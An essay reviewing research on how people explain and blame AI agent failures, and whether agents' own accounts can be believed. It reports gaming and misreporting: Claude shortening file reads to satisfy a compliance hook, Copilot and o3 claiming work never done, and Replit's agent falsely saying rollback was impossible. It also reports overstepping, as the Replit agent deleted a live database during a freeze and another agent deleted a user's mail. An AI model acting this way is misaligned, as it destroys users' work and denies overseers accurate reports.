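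Mittal and colleagues excluded pure capability failures, such as failing to solve a coding problem, along with outages and slow service. They also instructed the classifier to exclude crashes and other product bugs that didn't involve the agent's own decisions, and to prefer "no failure" when it was unclear whether the agent was at fault. These rules are sensible for a study of conduct, but they remove many of the posts in which a user would have said that something broke. For the remaining posts, the classifier recorded what the agent did but not the user's explanation of why.

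Issue trackers have the opposite bias, because anyone filing a report has to present the problem as something for developers to fix. Zhang (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined more than 3,800 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Errors in configuration, or in how the tool connects to other software, caused 37.3% of the bugs. Users most often reported connection errors (18.3%), terminal problems (14%) and failed commands (12.7%). Zhang drew on developers' replies as well as users' descriptions, so the 37.3% doesn't measure what users believed caused the bugs.

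No study appears to have counted how often users in forums or issue trackers see misbehavior as a bug, a trait or willful disregard. Such a count wouldn't be especially hard, since *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) already has a scheme for coding people's explanations by intent, capability, character and several other factors, though it applies the scheme to invented scenarios in experiments. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) comes a little closer for chatbots, reporting that 17.95% of reactions to a factual error called it minor and 11.79% attributed it to human error, such as unclear input. There is therefore no basis yet for saying whether most users think their agents defy them.

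### Broken or belligerent

Interviews reveal more about how people explain misbehavior, although the two most relevant studies concern chatbots more than agents. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 adults with varied jobs and levels of experience and showed them seven invented conversations, each depicting a different moral violation. In one, the AI belittles a user who has had a bad day, and in another it wins a suspicious series of coin tosses.

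Banks comes closest to counting competing explanations in a scenario where a user wants help structuring a paper and the chatbot recommends chaos, saying that "logical consistency is a prison". Twenty-five of the 28 participants called this bad behavior. Banks counted 36 mentions of belligerence, including arguing, insisting, ignoring the user and trying to take over, and 13 mentions of dysfunction, including being broken, hacked or poorly trained.

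Mentions of belligerence outnumber mentions of dysfunction almost three to one, but this doesn't show that people see will that much more often than they see a fault. The participant codes Banks lists for each theme show that 16 people mentioned belligerence and 11 mentioned dysfunction, including five who mentioned both. The themes also don't match the three readings neatly, since a hacked chatbot has a bug while a poorly trained one has a trait. Banks filed "not giving what is requested" under belligerence, though it could just as well describe a malfunction. The chatbot in the script really was combative, so "belligerent" was partly a description of its prose.

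The result was the opposite in a scenario about a holiday in Hawaii, in which the chatbot invented a hotel inside a volcano and a species of flying dog. Banks counted 19 mentions of hallucination, meaning untruth without intent, and seven of deception. All five people who mentioned deception also mentioned hallucination. People can evidently hold both explanations for a single answer, or switch between them within a few sentences, and a survey that allowed only one choice would miss this.

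In two of the scenarios the AI acts on its own, as an agent might. In the first, it bypasses the user and sends a military weather analysis to senior officers. In the second, it locks a worker out of leisure activities until a deadline has passed. Most participants disapproved of both. The most common complaint about the first was that the AI had acted without authorisation, but five participants had mixed feelings, mostly because they thought the AI intended to protect people and so was probably right to break protocol. Several said their verdict on the second depended on whether the user or a manager had asked for the restrictions. Users of real agents often can't tell who gave the agent its instructions.

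Participants blamed people as well as the AI in all seven scenarios. Some blamed programmers, reasoning that whatever the AI did must have come from them. Others blamed the user for arguing with a machine instead of walking away, or for writing a poor prompt. Experienced users blamed the prompt more often. When a chatbot revealed that it had been using a person's conversations to improve itself and increase profits, only six participants called this bad, and some participants thought the person should have known.

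Participants blamed users and programmers least for the chaotic writing advice, which was also the scenario in which they complained of belligerence. Perhaps people blame users and programmers less when an AI seems to have a will of its own. But the user in that conversation had asked an ordinary question, which may be enough to explain the result. Banks analysed the interviews alone and the sample was small, so neither explanation has much support yet.

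*The Siren Song of LLMs* asked 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 manipulative chatbot replies. Some participants saw the replies as attempts to persuade them, others saw only text prediction, and a third group combined the two views. People in the third group accepted that the model had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment.

Whom participants blamed depended on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot produced a list of academic references that looked fabricated, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. A model may be doing much the same thing when it invents a licence number as when it invents a reference, but participants seem to have regarded the first as a product decision and the second as something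 that models just do. One participant described both a malfunction and a motive, saying that the model was "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative".

Some of those who blamed the company thought it had made the model behave this way on purpose, while another participant suspected a technical issue. People can therefore see bad behavior as deliberate without thinking the AI chose it. But the study's design probably encouraged participants to look for someone to blame, because interviewers asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, explained the tactic to anyone who had missed it, and then asked who was responsible.

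People also mix explanations when nobody is interviewing them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases Reddit posts about new versions of ChatGPT. One user complained that GPT-5 had "pretended to have read my story". Another chose a model and complained that "it ignores me and uses whatever it feels like". This user attributed a product design decision to the model's attitude, since the company's software normally chooses which model answers before any model sees the message. A third wondered whether the company had removed a version to make room for voice and video features.

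### The agent that reread 30 lines

Someone working with an agent has more evidence than an interviewee, including logs of each command. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a programmer interprets such evidence.

The programmer kept coding rules in a file called CLAUDE2.md and was testing whether Claude would follow them better if it reread the file from time to time. They used a hook, a script that the harness runs at set moments, to send Claude the instructions. Claude first had to call the Read tool on the file, even if the contents were already in its context, and then output exactly "I reread CLAUDE2.md".

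Claude called the right tool on the right file at the right moment, but it used an optional setting that limits how much of a file the tool returns. In seven successive calls it read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines. The programmer saw only that the file had apparently been reread, and didn't notice the limit at the time. The post concludes that Claude "tricked" its user and calls the episode a "quiet mutiny".

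Several details suggest this. Claude met every requirement that the hook could check and missed only the one it couldn't, which in a person would suggest gaming the check. Claude had to add the limit to each call, so the short reads weren't an oversight. The reads got shorter when nobody objected. The programmer compares this to the normalization of deviance, in which unsafe practices spread because nothing bad happens at first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term in writing about the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

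The programmer had also tightened the instruction repeatedly. It first told Claude to read the file, then to read it before doing anything else, then to do so even if it had read it recently, and finally to make an actual tool call. After so many revisions, another workaround looks like determination. When the programmer asked for an explanation, Claude replied that it had "optimized against the check" and called this a bad habit.

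Claude's claim to have reread the file is the weakest evidence, although it sounds the worst. The programmer wrote that sentence and ordered Claude to output it exactly, so the wording doesn't show whether Claude wanted to mislead anyone. Claude could, however, have made the claim true by reading everything.

The shrinking numbers are ambiguous as well. The first short read came when the hook fired twice in a row, so Claude had just read the whole file and had little reason to read it again. The programmer admits that a person might have thought the same. After that, each short read may have stayed in the context as an example of how to respond to the hook, and a model that copies its own earlier responses would drift toward shorter reads without becoming any bolder.

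If this was a bug, the fault lay in the software around the model. The hook was a poor safeguard because it required a tool call but couldn't check how much the call returned. Commenters also suspected the harness, Claude Code. One had recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, and reported that some reminders the harness inserts never appear in the saved transcripts. If one of those reminders discouraged long reads, the programmer would not have known. Recording the full traffic would show whether one did, and running the same hook in another harness would show whether the model still made short reads.

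The programmer also considered that training may have given the model a tendency to take shortcuts, suggesting that developers train models to reach answers with less text, and that the same pressure that stops them from dwelling on irrelevant details leads them to skip things that matter. One commenter argued that Claude is especially inclined to discount orders that come in capital letters without a reason. Another agreed that Claude models tend to ignore instructions they don't understand, and said that ChatGPT models look for a way to show they complied with any instruction, useful or not. If the behavior is a trait of this kind, Claude should read the whole file once it knows why that matters, a different model should behave differently, and similar shortcuts should turn up in unrelated work. The post has one example of a shortcut in other work. The programmer asked Claude Fable 5 to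 handle an unusual case in some code, and it wrote code that detected the case and raised an error.

Claude willfully disregarded the order only if it had the order and broke it. It had the order each time because the hook had just inserted it, so compaction is not an excuse here, though it may have been for Yue's agent. Whether Claude broke the order is less clear. The order was to use the Read tool on the file, and it didn't specify how much to read. Most people would take "reread the file" to mean all of it, but the programmer called the behavior "malicious compliance", which concedes that Claude did what the words required.

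The programmer responded by making three changes at once: telling Claude not to shorten its reads, explaining what the rereading was for, and having it grade its own compliance and try again. That was a reasonable way to get on with the work, but it is useless as a diagnosis, because if the short reads stop, nobody can tell which change stopped them. Adding only the explanation would have tested whether Claude discounts orders given without reasons, and adding only the ban on short reads would have tested whether the wording was at fault. If Claude had found yet another way to avoid the file after the ban, the case that it was disregarding the instruction would have been much stronger.

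The post illustrates the stakes for readers who don't write code by replacing the coding rules with a deadly peanut allergy and having Claude put peanuts in a cookie recipe. Commenters objected that nobody had been in danger, and one thought Claude would have read everything if it had known a life depended on it. They were right to object, because the analogy makes Claude look indifferent to a death when it had only an unexplained order about a file of coding rules.

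Another commenter compared Claude to a blender, which nobody calls disobedient for failing to follow an instruction it has no button for. On this view, if Claude can't follow every instruction every time, its failures are limits, not disobedience. Someone replied that a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, stops and reports the exact line it can't process, and that Claude is surely more like a compiler than a blender. The reply has some force in this case, because the number of lines was in Claude's own command and Claude could have mentioned it. A further commenter thought that if people's safety depends on the instructions, it hardly matters whether Claude skips them out of willful refusal or trained habit. That seems right for deciding whether to rely on the agent, but anyone who wants to repair it still needs to know which one caused the failure.

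### "Lied", "lazy" and "sycophantic"

Much of that dispute is about vocabulary, and researchers disagree about vocabulary too. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the standard term "sycophantic" for models that flatter users and agree with their mistakes. A sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage, and they argue that a model has no interests and nothing to gain. They prefer "complacent", which describes a failure to question what the user says and implies no strategy.

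Their practical argument is stronger than their argument from definitions. A word that implies motives puts the blame on the model, although developers chose the rewards that produced the behavior. It also leads people to teach the model not to flatter instead of examining what the training rewarded. Researchers can measure complacency without a theory of what the model wants, for example by counting how often it accepts a false premise or corrects an error unasked. The same applies to complaints about agents. A user can check "it reported rereading the file after reading 30 lines" against the log, whereas "it lied about reading the file" can start an argument about the agent's character.

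It is hard to know which words to avoid, however. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the system as an intentional speaker. If "says" is suspect, so is almost every natural description of an agent. Lin recommends describing what a system can reliably do, and asking what kind of agency a description implies. The same advice rules out dismissive labels such as "just autocomplete".

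The best defence of motive words is that they are compact predictions, as Dennett argued for the intentional stance. A user who thinks of a model as "lazy" will expect shortcuts on long, repetitive work and wherever nobody checks the result. A more neutral phrase such as "trained to use less text" might lead to the same expectations, but only after some thought. The LessWrong programmer was reluctant to call a model lazy when it writes more code than any person could, but was sorely tempted to do so by the error-raising shortcut. The post's advice to explain the purpose of a rule and check the work also treats Claude rather like a colleague. One of Claude's defenders predicted its behavior in the same way, saying that an employee given the same unexplained order would probably skim the first few lines too.

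Neutral terms can also hide a distinction that users need. In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues built from Reddit reports, GitHub's Copilot said it had created a file and updated three others, but the new file was empty and the other three were unchanged. The term "execution misrepresentation" applies whether a tool returned a false success message to the agent or the agent never attempted the edits. Someone who says "it lied" usually means that the agent had enough information to tell that its report was false. Users can often check that claim against the log.

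The drawback is that these words can also lead users to wrong predictions. A lazy person could do the job if somebody insisted, so a user who thinks an agent is lazy may insist, which achieves nothing if the rule is missing from the agent's context. The commenter with the blender pointed out that a person who follows 80% of instructions could presumably follow them all, but a machine may be unable to. It therefore makes sense to judge a motive word by which of its predictions come true. "Lazy" is fairly accurate for the agent that read 30 lines. "Lied" is a poor description because it implies that the agent chose to say something false, when the programmer had chosen the words.

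There is little evidence so far that words implying a motive misdirect blame, as Germani and Spitale fear, and their own main example counts against it. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, the company called the behavior sycophantic and still traced it to training that had rewarded agreeable answers.

Members of the public might be more easily misled. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either humanlike or neutral wording. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for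 various harms before and after reading.

The wording made no substantial difference to these rankings or to other opinions about AI. Views did shift in a separate group that read articles warning of AI's dangers, so the experiment could detect a change. This is decent evidence that reading a few humanlike phrases in a single sitting doesn't move blame onto the machine. But the humanlike and neutral texts were calm explanations of a technology, so the result may not apply to users who have just lost a day's work to an agent that said it had finished.

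## When do people blame the agent rather than its user or its maker?

A user whose agent has destroyed a day's work can blame the agent, the company that made it, or themselves. Psychologists study such choices by inventing an incident, changing one detail at a time, and asking uninvolved people how much blame each party deserves. Their answers vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on what they are told about who intended the harm and who could have prevented it.

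### Whose idea it was

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five studies with people in Britain and the United States. In the first, a user named Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention banks or crime. The AI considers various options, decides hacking is the best, and takes millions of dollars from a bank and its customers.

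Fifty people rated Brown and the AI on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they blamed the AI more than Brown (78 against 45). They also saw the AI as more of a cause (80 against 42) and better able to foresee the harm (68 against 38). Of the explanations they gave for their ratings, 26% concerned intent or foresight, 20% concerned the AI's autonomy, and 18% concerned a broken norm.

The second study changed who thought of the hacking. When Brown told the AI to make money "by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank", his blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. The AI still did the hacking, so people weren't simply blaming whoever was closest to the harm. (This version also called Brown "a malicious user", which can't have helped him.)

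In another version, Brown asked for nothing. He told the AI that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank. The blame ratings were 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown, almost the same as when he had asked for money. Oddly, he got about as much blame for talking about his plans as for giving a careless order. The questionnaire may be part of the reason, since a slider with Brown's name on it could lead participants to think he deserves some blame.

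Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table combines the blame ratings from both arrangements.

| Part played in the hacking | Blame when a human played it | Blame when an AI played it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank because of that order | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Only told the other to make money quickly | 49.7 | 25.9 |
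| Heard only "make money" and chose to hack | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human gets more blame in every row, by 20 to 40 points. The first study doesn't show that people are harder on AI than on humans, because its comparison is between an AI that chose a crime and a human who hadn't. The comparison in the table isn't randomised, because the human and AI columns come from separately recruited groups. Their average ages differed by about seven years, though age is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

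The gap is widest when the agent is following an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI under orders seems to have little choice, whereas a person who hacks a bank on request could have refused. They draw on the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model (2000), in which blame depends on whether someone acted freely, how directly the act produced the harm, and whether they wanted and expected the result. This explanation fits the ratings, but the researchers didn't ask participants how much control they thought the AI had.

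### Adding the company and dividing the agent

Those stories didn't mention the AI's developer. The fourth study added one, and it had done something wrong in both versions. In the version where Brown explicitly ordered the hacking, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Brown got 88 for blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the other version, Brown only asked for money and the AI chose to commit the crime, while the developer had failed to test the system properly. People blamed the developer most, at 82, followed by the AI at 68 and Brown at 36.

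When the story included a developer, the AI's ratings barely changed, but Brown's blame fell from 50 to 36. This happened even though the new story gave people another reason to blame him. He went grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it constantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human reduces the blame on other humans but not on the AI. They see this as evidence against the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will be answerable for what an autonomous system does.

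The fall in Brown's blame was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the comparison is again between groups from separate studies. The developer was negligent in both versions, so the study can't show how much people would blame a company that had tested its product carefully. Users of real agents seldom know how carefully the company tested them.

In the fifth study, the story divided the AI into a language model, which worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Brown had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the two parts about equally (48 and 50). When he had only asked for money, they blamed the tool more (79) than the language model (70). The difference was small but strange, because in an ordinary agent the model chooses the commands that the harness runs. Users who reason this way could fault the harness for the model's choices. The story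 may have encouraged this by describing the tool as acting "autonomously".

The paper also reports that dividing the AI into a language model and a tool reduced its rating as a cause from 79.5 to 68.7. That seems to be a mistake, since 68.7 is the language model's score alone. The two parts average about 73.5, and the tool's score of 78.4 is close to the undivided AI's. The effect on Brown is clearer, since his blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party separately, so adding a party didn't require them to lower his rating. They may have felt that he was less responsible when the machine had two parts.

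### What the agent knew

The bank stories make it plain that the AI understood what it was doing. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, varied what the agent knew. They asked 513 Americans about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions many people fell ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody fell ill.

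Knowledge had by far the largest influence on blame, with an effect size of 0.219, compared with 0.038 for whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. People were about as willing to say that the robot knew as that the human did. Stuart and Kneer suspected this was a figure of speech, so they offered weaker wordings, such as "had information" or "knew" in quotation marks. Participants didn't prefer these for the robot. A user who complains that an agent "knew the rule" may therefore mean it fairly literally, and will probably blame the agent more for that reason.

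The experiment also found that participants blamed the robot less when its fertilizer made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. People usually blame a human more when the outcome is worse, so Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They offer several possible reasons. Once someone is hurt, people may look for a human who is really responsible. They may also use blame to teach, correcting the robot when luck prevents harm but turning to the humans behind it when harm occurs. Or they may want to make an example of somebody, which doesn't work with a robot because punishing it won't deter other robots.

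The data don't show which of these explanations is right, and the effect itself needs to be replicated. The difference in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Participants put plenty of blame on the bank-hacking AI after a very costly theft, but Carro and Lagnado had no version in which the theft failed, so this result isn't a counterexample.

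### Seeing a mind in the machine

Research on robots suggests that people blame machines more when they look or act like people. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. In another, people gave a robot more blame and more credit when it behaved autonomously, even if that behavior had contributed nothing to the result. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe a study in which a robot without autonomy got about as much blame as the surroundings, while an autonomous robot got almost as much as the human working with it. They also cite a study that found the opposite, in which people held a partner more responsible when it seemed less able to think and act for itself.

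In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether seeing a mind in an AI causes people to blame it. Participants read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 people divided responsibility among four parties, on average giving 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who thought the AI could plan or feel emotions gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

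That was only a correlation, so Joo next gave some participants an AI with the personality of a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and owned a dog. This raised blame for the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Blame for the programmer and the company stayed at around 6 and, if anything, rose slightly. In the third study, where the shares again had to add up to 100%, a guitar-playing AI called Tony got 10% of the responsibility, compared with 6% for an AI without a personality. The company's share fell from 29% to 23%.

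Joo warns that companies could use a human-like AI as a scapegoat, but also that the result depends on how blame is measured. The second warning deserves more weight, because when shares of blame must total 100%, any increase in the AI's share has to reduce someone else's. When participants could rate each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. Both changes in the third study were also so small that they reached significance only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

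Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge harm involving AI and found little or no connection between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it. The jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings correlated only weakly with how much fault they assigned to the AI in the stories (0.12 for planning and self-control, 0.11 for feeling), and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't contradict Joo, who changed how people saw the particular AI in the story. Two-thirds of the jurors also gave their everyday systems a zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation in those ratings to correlate with blame.

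### When the AI can't bear the blame

A court can't order an AI to pay damages, because the AI isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign blame when they can't blame the AI. Their 199 American participants each judged two of four invented cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. They then learned that the AI couldn't legally be at fault, and divided the 100% again without it.

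One case closely resembles the failures that users of agents report. Two neighbours, who own a restaurant and an electronics shop, share a server. The restaurant owner gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop. The AI finds the disk full, assumes orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the orders belong to the shop, which loses $100,000. The shop's owner had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels.

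Jurors assigned the AI some of the fault in 37% of the verdicts on this case. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but pointed out that it could delete only what the company's settings allowed. Across all four cases, 36% of jurors blamed the AI at least once. Jurors blamed it much less often in the two cases where the company's product hadn't contributed to the harm.

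In an example of how the researchers traced the blame, three jurors gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. They then divided the fault again without the AI. One juror moved the AI's 15% to the company, which gave the victim 10%, the company 55% and the user 35%. Another raised everyone's share in proportion, to about 12%, 47% and 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so removing the AI reduced the company's share.

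Blame "leaked" to the victim or the user in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, if the company is expected to inherit all of the AI's blame. If blame is expected to follow proportional shares, it leaked in 27%. The higher figure assumes that the AI's fault rightfully belongs to the company, which is a respectable legal position but not one the jurors had agreed to. The 27% is better evidence that people changed their minds about the humans. In the server case, the victim and the user are different people. Someone like Summer Yue, who lost her own mail to an agent she had set up, is both, so blame that leaked to either the victim or the user would reach her.

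### Why the results conflict

The bank-hacking AI got 78 out of 100 for blame, Joo's AIs got about 8% of the responsibility, and mock jurors assigned the AI nothing in three-quarters of their verdicts. These results differ partly because a rating out of 100 isn't comparable to a share of 100%, which shrinks whenever the researcher lists another party. But the form of the question can't be the whole explanation, since Joo's AIs also scored low on the separate seven-point scales.

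Mentioning the maker in the story also affects blame, most of all when people divide the blame into shares. When people rated each party separately, adding a negligent developer lowered the user's blame but didn't change the AI's.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result, as the swapped roles showed. Studies of driving have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which the automated driver got less blame than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which automated drivers got more blame than human ones. Reviewing earlier work, Carro and Lagnado find that people held AI more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, blamed the two about equally in healthcare, and blamed AI less than a human or a company in farming. Different standards for different fields could produce this pattern, but so could differences between the stories in who is involved, what each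 party knew or what rule somebody broke.

Malle's path model of blame, which treats intended harm differently from accidents, explains the results better. In the bank story with the vague request, the AI chooses to commit a crime without a good reason. When Brown orders the hacking, his order gives the AI some reason, and participants blame it less. The mock jurors' cases were all accidents, so blame depended on who had a duty to prevent the harm and who could have prevented it. Few participants seem to have thought that software had such a duty, as people usually do. The model also fits the heavy blame that participants gave the negligent developer, who had not intended any theft.

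Nguyen and colleagues tested part of this by comparing pairs of people or companies that a juror thought had caused the harm by accident. When the model predicted more blame for one party, that party got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the same shares of fault were assigned at random. When the model predicted equal blame, the shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% at random. The model is therefore good at predicting who gets more blame but poor at predicting how much. It also doesn't explain why a robot should get less blame for a worse outcome.

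If this account is right, people who see an agent's behavior as willful disregard will mostly blame the agent, while people who attribute it to a bug or a trait will look for a human who should have prevented it. No single experiment has yet varied all of this, so the account is still only a way to organise results from studies that differ in many other respects.

### The wish to punish

Some people want to punish the agent as well as blame it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54 on the same scale).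 A good number, however, wanted no punishment for the machines.

They didn't expect punishment to achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, they doubted that it would give the machine what it deserved (−0.89) or deter it from doing the same again (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own property, which a machine would need to pay a fine. Reform was the only purpose they thought punishment might serve, since they thought an AI could learn from its mistakes (0.55).

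In Lima and colleagues' data, people who believed in deterrence or retribution were keener to punish an AI (correlations of 0.34 and 0.28), but those who expected it to learn from its mistakes were no keener than anyone else (−0.02). These results conflict with their suggestion that reform may be the main reason people want to punish AI. The urge to punish an AI seems to have more in common with the urge to punish a person than with the wish to correct a program.

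People may even pay to punish a machine. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe an experiment in which a computer program divided a sum of money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own share so that the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims of AI harm remain aggrieved whatever the law does. Fining the developer may feel like punishing the wrong party, and people may not see deleting the software as a punishment. However, the evidence comes from war, medicine and a money game. Somebody who uninstalls an agent after losing their files could be punishing it or simply protecting the files they have left.

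### Judging one's own agent

The participants in all these blame experiments read about other people's AI, and the researchers told them what had happened. The bank story opens with "Investigations confirmed", then reports what the AI considered and decided. The mock jurors also received a sentence on each party's duties and abilities, such as that the company could easily have made the AI ask before deleting files. A user looking at an empty folder has none of this information and needs to find out whether the agent still had the rule and whether the company had changed something. On the path model, those facts largely determine who deserves the blame.

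Hindsight bias also distorts judgement. Stedtler and Leventi cite research showing that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame the victim. Yue's critics already knew the mail had been deleted when they said she should have seen it coming.

Users also have a stake in who gets blamed. The closest evidence is an experiment by Dong and Bocian (2024). According to Joo's summary, people who made decisions jointly with an AI tended to take responsibility for good outcomes and assign it to the AI for bad ones. When they judged wrongdoing by other people who had worked with an AI, they didn't shift responsibility to the AI in the same way. If users of agents behave like this, experiments with uninvolved readers underestimate how much users blame their agents.

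Some users, however, blame themselves. Yue called her own part a "rookie mistake", and several newcomers who watched an agent freeze blamed their own ignorance. But an expert may admit a mistake in public to protect a reputation for honesty, and newcomers may not know enough to blame the product, so neither case shows that users are generally fair to their agents. There seems to be no experiment on people whose own agent has just failed at a task they cared about. Researchers could give people real work to delegate, make the agent fail for a known reason such as a lost instruction, and compare whom they blame with whom strangers watching the same session blame.

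## Can an agent's own account of its error be believed?

When files vanish, asking the agent seems to be the quickest way to find out what happened. Summer Yue asked hers, and it told her that it remembered her rule and had broken it. Agents answer readily, usually with an apology. They are often right about what they did, because the commands they ran are normally still in their context. But they are much less reliable about why they did it, which a user needs to know to tell whether the cause was a bug, a trait, or willful disregard.

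### How the model produces its answer

When a user asks "Why did you delete that?", the model answers the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text in its context. It can report the commands it ran, much as a person reading the log could. But it has no separate record of why it ran them, so it may just give a reason that fits the rest of the text.

By the time a user asks an agent about its error, some of the relevant text may be gone from the agent's context. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some products remove that reasoning once the turn is over. Compaction may also have removed the rule the agent broke, or even the record of what it did, such as a deletion. The model that answers may not be the one that acted, because a harness can switch models between the act and the question. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while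 testing deletion safeguards* reports a case in which the harness had automatically switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, though that switch came before the deletion.

The user's question is always in the context, however, and a model can make up an entire confession from it. The blogger at AI Weirdness started a new conversation with ChatGPT and complained about things it had never done. It apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive, and explained that it had relied too much on "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It also apologised for bad advice on when to plant radishes, explained why it had given the advice and promised to do better. The blogger concludes that chatbots' apologies and self-reflections are "meaningless". That goes too far for agents, which usually have a log to draw on, but the radish example shows that a model can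 give a sensible and specific explanation for something it never did.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in "Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model" (2025) that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no way to do so in these tests. When a user challenged a wrong result, it sometimes blamed a mistake in copying the output. The researchers suggest that this happened partly because the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning, so it made up an account of how it had reached its answer.

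Training probably makes models more likely to admit mistakes when accused, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is long obsolete, but the result is a good reason not to begin by accusing an agent of an error.

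People invent reasons too. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice.

### Four agents explain themselves

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

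The agent's story changed as Lemkin questioned it. At first it said that the database looked empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login, according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. Then it admitted to running a database command without permission. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that it said it had "panicked" on seeing the empty database. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted everything without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed, so most of the confession came from his question. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent, when asked, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. It also told him that he couldn't get the data back.

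| The agent's claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Something had cleared the database since the last login | Misleading: Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted the data |
| It had acted without permission | Consistent with Lemkin's account of the freeze |
| It had panicked | Nothing to check this against |
| A rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible | False: Lemkin tried one and recovered the data |

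The claim about the rollback could have done the most damage, since a user who believed it might have given up. The Stack found that Replit's own introductory documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, so the agent was probably guessing about a product it knew little about. Hackaday repeated the claim as fact, telling readers that Replit had no rollback features.

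The claim about panic has a different problem. If the database looked empty before the agent ran its command, the command can't explain why. Something may have gone wrong earlier, and the confession draws attention away from that. The confession also leaves out a weakness in the product. Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, heise reports, and the company responded by separating them. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that he would challenge the agent's account if it happened again.

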